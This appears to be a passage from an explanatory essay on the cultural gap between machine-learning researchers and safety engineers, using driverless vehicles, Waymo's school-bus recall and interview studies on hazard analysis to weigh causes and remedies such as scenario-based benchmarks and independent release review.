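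For known hazards, Dietterich proposes that designers define a safety margin around each dangerous state and fit sensors that detect when the system enters that margin. Examples include passing too close to an object and extreme braking or steering.

He also describes a near miss that such sensors would not detect. A car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, but a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car records that it kept the required distance because the pedestrian's reaction hid the violation.

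To find such cases, an analyst has to work out what would have happened without the jump. Suppose the pedestrian was walking towards the car's path at one metre per second, and was 1.5 metres from it one second before the car passed. She then jumped back, and the car passed 2.5 metres away from her. The analyst

1. uses the recording to estimate her speed and direction before she reacted
2. removes the jump
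3. recalculates her position as the car passes, which is 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5 metres from its path

The event counts as a near miss because 0.5 metres is less than two metres. This depends on an assumption about what she would otherwise have done. If she had been about to stop at the kerb anyway, there was no near miss. The car might also have braked for her if she had kept walking. Dietterich points to Judea Pearl's theory of causality as the formal basis for such calculations, but leaves practical methods for detecting near misses to future research.

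### Fast fixes and lost evidence

According to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, Waymo has argued that recall procedures do not suit software that improves continuously. Updating software quickly is a real advantage. The 12 known citations fell within 51 days, and at that rate there would have been about 86 if a fix had taken a year to reach every car.

Each update also weakens the link between the system on the road and the record of its predecessors. Developers can keep part of that evidence by comparing versions, with the same kind of limit that applies to simulator tests:

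P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version fails where the old one succeeds)

Suppose a shuttle's old software has handled 300,000 encounters without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below one in 100,000. The developers then run the new version on recordings of those encounters. If it causes no new failures, the rate of new failures is also below one in 100,000, so the new version's total failure rate is below two in 100,000. But if only 200 of the recordings include a stopped school bus, the upper limit on the rate of new failures in that scenario is 1.5 percent. The recordings also don't capture how people would react if the shuttle drove differently.

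An urgent fix for a known danger can justify this loss of evidence, especially if the developers restrict the service until they have tested it. Developers can release routine improvements less often and test each one for longer. It also helps to keep an urgent fix small. Waymo's November release combined the correction with other changes to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell from the incident record what each change did.

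## The difference in culture between machine learning and safety engineering

Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have often learned different ideas of what good work is. These ideas, along with rules and budgets, help determine whether a company releases a software fix within days or tests it for months.

A community's culture here means what it rewards, what it teaches newcomers and what it accepts as proof. Suppose the driverless shuttle's developers report only the detector's average accuracy. Their field's culture is the cause if they know how to calculate an error rate for each scenario and nobody would object to reporting it, but they leave it out because reviewers and colleagues ask only for the average. If they don't know how to calculate those rates, they lack technical knowledge, which a short course could supply. If a manager told them to hide a bad result at dusk,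 the company has a poor safety culture, whatever its staff studied.

### Four contrasts

The difference Dietterich describes between average and worst-case accuracy affects which results earn credit. A researcher who raises a benchmark score from 96.9 to 97.0 percent can publish the result, even if the new model is worse on a rare kind of picture. A safety engineer would reject the new model if those pictures show children at dusk.

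Frueh quotes Pappas, the National Academies committee's chair, as saying that safety engineers restrict the domain until the system performs safely within it, whereas machine-learning researchers try to "develop a model that generalizes across all environments". The committee connects this ambition with the lack of a stated ODD. If a model is supposed to work everywhere, the only description of its environments is whatever the training and test data contain.

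Machine-learning researchers also evaluate the model alone, while safety engineers evaluate the whole system in use. The National Academies committee judges that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on performance in expected conditions, have recently begun to study slightly changed conditions, and have largely neglected recovery from unexpected ones. For the shuttle, that would mean paying a lot of attention to the detector's score on clear pictures, some to its score in light rain, and hardly any to what the vehicle does when mud covers the lens.

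Aviation engineers expect an independent authority to accept their evidence before anyone flies, whereas many software companies release a product early and correct it afterwards. The National Academies committee observes that people may then presume a machine-learning product works until it fails.

These are tendencies with many exceptions. The researchers who compete to verify neural networks study worst cases, for example.

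### How often researchers study the other side's problems

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, who work on safety, were uneasy about the spread of machine learning. They expected to find much more research on putting it into safety-critical systems than on whether the resulting systems were safe. For *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021), they searched 16 conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 for titles that combined a word such as "safety" or "risk" with a machine-learning term. They found 140 relevant papers, some of which count in more than one column below.

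| Where the papers appeared | Using machine learning in safety-critical systems | Safety of systems with learned components | Using machine learning to analyse safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (5 venues) | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering (5) | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning (6) | 23 | 19 | 11 |

The first two columns are about equal, so the expected gap did not appear. Askarpour and colleagues say the gap would have appeared before 2020, when papers on the safety of learned components became more common. Safety researchers mainly treated machine learning as a tool for tasks such as finding patterns in accident records, and wrote no more about the safety of learned components than machine-learning researchers did.

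Askarpour and colleagues then added two transport conferences and dropped the safety words from the search, because safety matters in nearly all work on vehicles. They found many papers on using machine learning, but one conference had no papers in six years on the safety of learned components, and the other had only a couple. The wider search inflates the number of papers on use, but it does not explain why there were almost none on safety.

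Searching by title is crude because it misses a paper on distribution shift that doesn't have "safety" in its title. It also picked up at least two papers on "safe screening", a way of speeding up statistical calculations that is unrelated to preventing injuries. The column totals differ slightly from the survey's overall counts of 38, 36 and 74. The small absolute count, 19 papers in six years from conferences that now publish thousands a year, is more informative than the ratios.

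The data end before most of the standards for learned components appeared, and contact between the communities has probably grown since. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes a US National Science Foundation programme that selected projects on the safety of autonomous systems that learn. The programme's workshop also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing, and one discussion question was how to trade worst-case guarantees against statistical ones. Repeating the 2021 count with newer papers would show whether the rise in 2020 lasted.

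### Interviews about hazard analysis

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer took about five minutes to introduce each of two methods from safety engineering. One was FMEA, which Schmitt and colleagues later adapted to the training pipeline. The other was System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts start from the losses to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and identify when each control action would be unsafe. For the shuttle's brake command, the unsafe cases include failing to send it when it is needed, sending it when it isn't, and sending it late.

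The interviewees liked the structure of both methods but doubted that their companies would adopt them. Companies reward research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching features, and risk assessment can delay both. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person. STPA requires a model of the entire machine-learning system, and a research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write one down.

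None of this concerned physical safety. Only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers, and none had expertise in safety engineering. People whose job is to question a launch may also see their colleagues as more reckless than those colleagues really are. The interviews are good evidence that rewards work this way in some large technology companies, but weaker evidence about carmakers.

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight: four from industry, three consultants and a university instructor. According to the interviewees, formal hazard analysis is mostly used in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. Other companies often skipped it because it takes time, and some avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could blame them later for having known. One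 engineer complained that colleagues withheld details from a safety team they considered not "technical enough". But one company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred.

Eight interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. None of the eight mentioned specialised software for hazard analysis, for example. Even if they had been a random sample, up to 31 percent of similar practitioners could be using such software, because

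(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

Martelaro and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, so the sample was not random. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance so they could get approval to speak. The sample may be missing the companies with the most to hide.

### Two views of one data problem

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. Data leakage happens when test data overlap with training data. One machine-learning engineer recalled mixing the pictures from all the company's vehicles and randomly assigning 70 percent to training and 30 percent to validation. A car takes many pictures of the same scene, so near copies end up in both sets and the validation score is higher than it should be.

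All ten people gave similar basic definitions of leakage, but their concerns depended on their jobs. The six who prepared data and built or tested models had all encountered leakage, and thought of it as a mistake in dividing the data. The two system designers and two verification engineers had never encountered it, and thought about whether the data represented every scenario. One system designer did not consider leakage at all, because it arises only during implementation.

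Both views are incomplete. A test set with no overlap with the training data may contain no children at dusk, and a set with 600 pictures of children at dusk may consist of near copies of the training pictures. The engineers found their leaks in academic projects and early trials, well before production, so the study documents a difference in outlook but no resulting danger. The study covers one company, and three of its five authors work for Volvo Cars.

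### What universities teach

There is less evidence about teaching. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) compared the required software-engineering courses at five universities in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia to find which machine-learning topics they lacked. This comparison covers what software engineers learn about machine learning, not how many machine-learning degrees require any safety engineering. On the latter, the National Academies committee reports only that courses on safe autonomy are "emerging", without counting them.

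Individual courses show that teaching across the divide is possible. *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (2024) mentions a course that Kästner and Kang created on building better systems with or around AI components. *The Significance of Symbolic Logic for Scientific Education* (2024) describes a course on computer-controlled physical systems. Its students almost never have a background in both physical engineering and formal methods, and often have neither, yet they learn to prove safety properties of complex systems.

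### Does culture make systems unsafe?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Machine-learning researchers earn recognition for average performance on benchmarks and for speed.
2. Engineers who trained in that community bring the same priorities to cars and medical devices.
3. Those priorities lead them to neglect rare, dangerous errors and the safeguards against them.
4. Safety engineers, who would notice the omission, are absent or arrive too late.

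If all four are true, products with learned components are more dangerous than they need to be, and culture is a cause.

The interviews support the first premise, as do committee members from the machine-learning community. The literature survey and the engineer whose colleagues withheld information give some support to the fourth. The National Academies committee also reports "minimal interaction" between the communities.

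The evidence for the middle two premises is weaker. None of these studies compares products by the training of the people who made them. The main faults behind Uber's fatal crash were in hand-written rules and the supervision of operators, although the company's earlier removal of several layers of protection seems to fit the premises. Engineers can evidently combine the two traditions, since Waymo depends heavily on machine learning but also uses hazard analysis, and its cars crash far less often than human drivers.

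The committee nevertheless writes that machine-learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks". This broad statement about many thousands of people rests on the committee's experience.

### Incentives, tools and regulation

Commercial pressure could produce the same neglect in any field. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. The subsystem contained no machine learning and Boeing had decades of experience in safety engineering, so such experience does not protect a company from business pressure. But commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since university researchers with nothing to sell also report average accuracy.

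Missing tools are another possible cause. The National Academies committee points out that safety standards require interpretability and traceability, which are still research problems for learned components. But reporting errors by scenario takes only a labelled test set and a table, so a lack of tools does not explain why researchers rarely do it.

Weak regulation is the best-supported explanation for differences between sectors, since airliners need approval before they carry passengers and American cars need none before sale. Earlier research cited by Martelaro and colleagues suggests that professionals do most of their hazard analysis because of regulation.

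Regulation and culture are hard to separate because decades of regulation shape what engineers consider normal. Rismani and colleagues note that safety methods took hold in medical devices and cars alongside changes in both regulation and organisations. A better test would compare teams inside one company that have the same deadlines and rules but different training, and count the hazards each team misses.

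### The case against safety engineering

Some of safety engineers' habits also deserve criticism. Their software standards developed from the assumption that engineers can find and remove every mistake, which leaves no place for a component whose developers know it will sometimes be wrong. The National Academies committee reports that some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. Such bans apply no matter how thoroughly a model has been tested.

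The standards also change slowly. The current general functional safety standard dates from 2010, two years before AlexNet, the neural network whose results on ImageNet made deep learning popular in computer vision. According to the National Academies, the international working group writing requirements for AI in functional safety formed only in late 2023.

Delay can cost lives. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes over 271.3 million miles in which human drivers would have had 58. At two million miles a week, or 104 million a year, keeping a fleet with that record off the road for one year would lead to about

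(58 − 3) / 271.3 × 104 ≈ 21

extra serious crashes, if its passengers travelled with average human drivers instead. A rule that allowed each learned component only one error in a billion would have kept the whole fleet off the road. The committee accepts the general point that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. Its example is the Wright brothers, who accepted more risk than people accept in flight today. They were mostly risking their own lives, however, whereas a pedestrian has not agreed to take part in a trial of driverless cars.

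Safety engineers also lack good evidence for some of their own methods. Martelaro and colleagues cite work by Rae and others that questions the usefulness of hazard analysis, because it is unclear whether and how practitioners use it. It is awkward for safety engineers to demand strict proof from machine-learning developers while relying on methods that few people have evaluated.

### How safety engineers can reply

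Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies to catastrophic failures, not to every error of a learned component. The limit therefore allows fallible components, though designers must add safeguards, and it does not justify an outright ban on machine learning.

They can also point out that the estimate of 21 crashes depends on hindsight. Cruise and Waymo ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time, and a regulator could not have told from either company's promises which fleet would do better. Restricting the ODD lets a service begin while its developer collects evidence, so the choice is rarely between full release and none. The National Academies committee mentions supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, as a way to test AI products before wider use.

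Many safety rules exist because of past accidents. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". A hasty revision could remove a protection whose purpose people have forgotten. The committee suggests issuing guidance documents while the formal standards are being revised, as EASA has done with its concept papers.

The criticism about evidence is harder to answer. Commercial aviation is extremely safe, but engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades as hazard analysis, so its safety record does not show how much each contributed.

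### Joint teams and better benchmarks

One remedy is to put safety engineers and machine-learning engineers on the same team from the start, so that they can agree on what counts as data leakage before anyone splits the data. *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) finds that researchers have made several recommendations for mixed teams but have seldom evaluated those recommendations from practitioners' perspectives.

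A new kind of benchmark may have a better chance of changing the culture, because it would use rewards that machine-learning researchers already respond to. An earlier benchmark, ImageNet, changed what a whole field worked on. The National Academies committee proposes public data sets divided into scenarios, each with a stated severity of harm. Developers would have to keep the risk below a limit for a range of scenario mixes, including the worst one.

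Suppose the share of shuttle encounters that involve a child at dusk is *q*, and that a detector's misses injure *d* people per million daylight encounters and *k* per million dusk encounters. Then

injuries per million encounters = (1 − q) · d + q · k

The table compares detector B, the safer of the two shuttle detectors discussed earlier, with an invented detector C.

| | Detector B | Detector C |
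|---|---|---|
| Injuries per million daylight encounters | 10 | 100 |
| Injuries per million dusk encounters | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Total per million if 1% of encounters are at dusk | 110 | 129 |
| Total per million if 3% are at dusk | 310 | 187 |

Detector B is slightly better with today's mix. If a new school could raise the dusk share to 3 percent, detector C is the safer choice, and a benchmark that scored detectors on the worst mix in the range would rank C first.

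Such a benchmark would need agreed figures for harm, which people would dispute. Developers could also tune their models to the published scenarios. The National Academies committee suggests that independent experts regularly change and randomise the scenarios used to test deployed systems, and this could protect benchmarks too. Even then, a good detector score would be little evidence that the vehicle's brakes or fallback work.

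### Training, review and a new discipline

The committee wants graduate courses on safety-critical systems with learned components, and it wants computer science departments to teach safety engineering. According to Frueh, committee member Jonathan How said that companies could also give their current engineers more training. Training fills gaps in knowledge but does not change what employers reward, so a graduate who has mastered STPA may still work for a manager who judges engineers by how many launches they complete.

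The committee also proposes changing the rules for groups that deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems. It wants a degree of planning and oversight similar to that for experiments on people in the United States, where researchers must first submit their plans to an institutional review board. This would bring independent review to developers who are used to releasing first, though its value would depend on whether the reviewers understood both machine learning and safety engineering and could refuse permission.

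Pappas goes further and calls for a new engineering discipline. The National Academies committee's model is the field of cyber-physical systems, which studies computer-controlled machines. US funding agencies made that field a research priority early this century, and the committee credits the effort with a profound impact in health care, transport and other sectors, but does not measure the impact. A new discipline would take years to build, and its members might form a third community with its own conferences.

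Kroll and colleagues argue that existing methods for analysing whole systems, including the organisations that run them, already apply to AI. They doubt that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. Most of the committee's ten research gaps concern learned components and their data, and Kroll and colleagues consider better components necessary but not enough for safety.

### Why a company cannot install a culture

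In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues also follow the sociologist Susan Silbey in objecting to engineers who treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. Remedies such as training, documents and job titles do not reduce risk predictably, because people may comply outwardly without changing how they work.

In experiments on group decisions, an appointed devil's advocate has limited effect if the others know it is only a role. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold was riskier, but the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues conclude that, besides letting people speak, an organisation has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive.

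Their evidence consists largely of well-known disasters, so it cannot show how many organisations rushed their work and had no accident. It is also not entirely independent of the interviews about FMEA and STPA, since Kroll and Smart co-wrote both works. Still, their advice is specific enough to try. The shuttle's developer could decide now that no release may go out if the detector misses more than 0.5 percent of children at dusk, and give the power to stop a release to a safety engineer whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. Managers could write that rule quickly, but its effect on safety would depend on whether they followed it when a launch was late.
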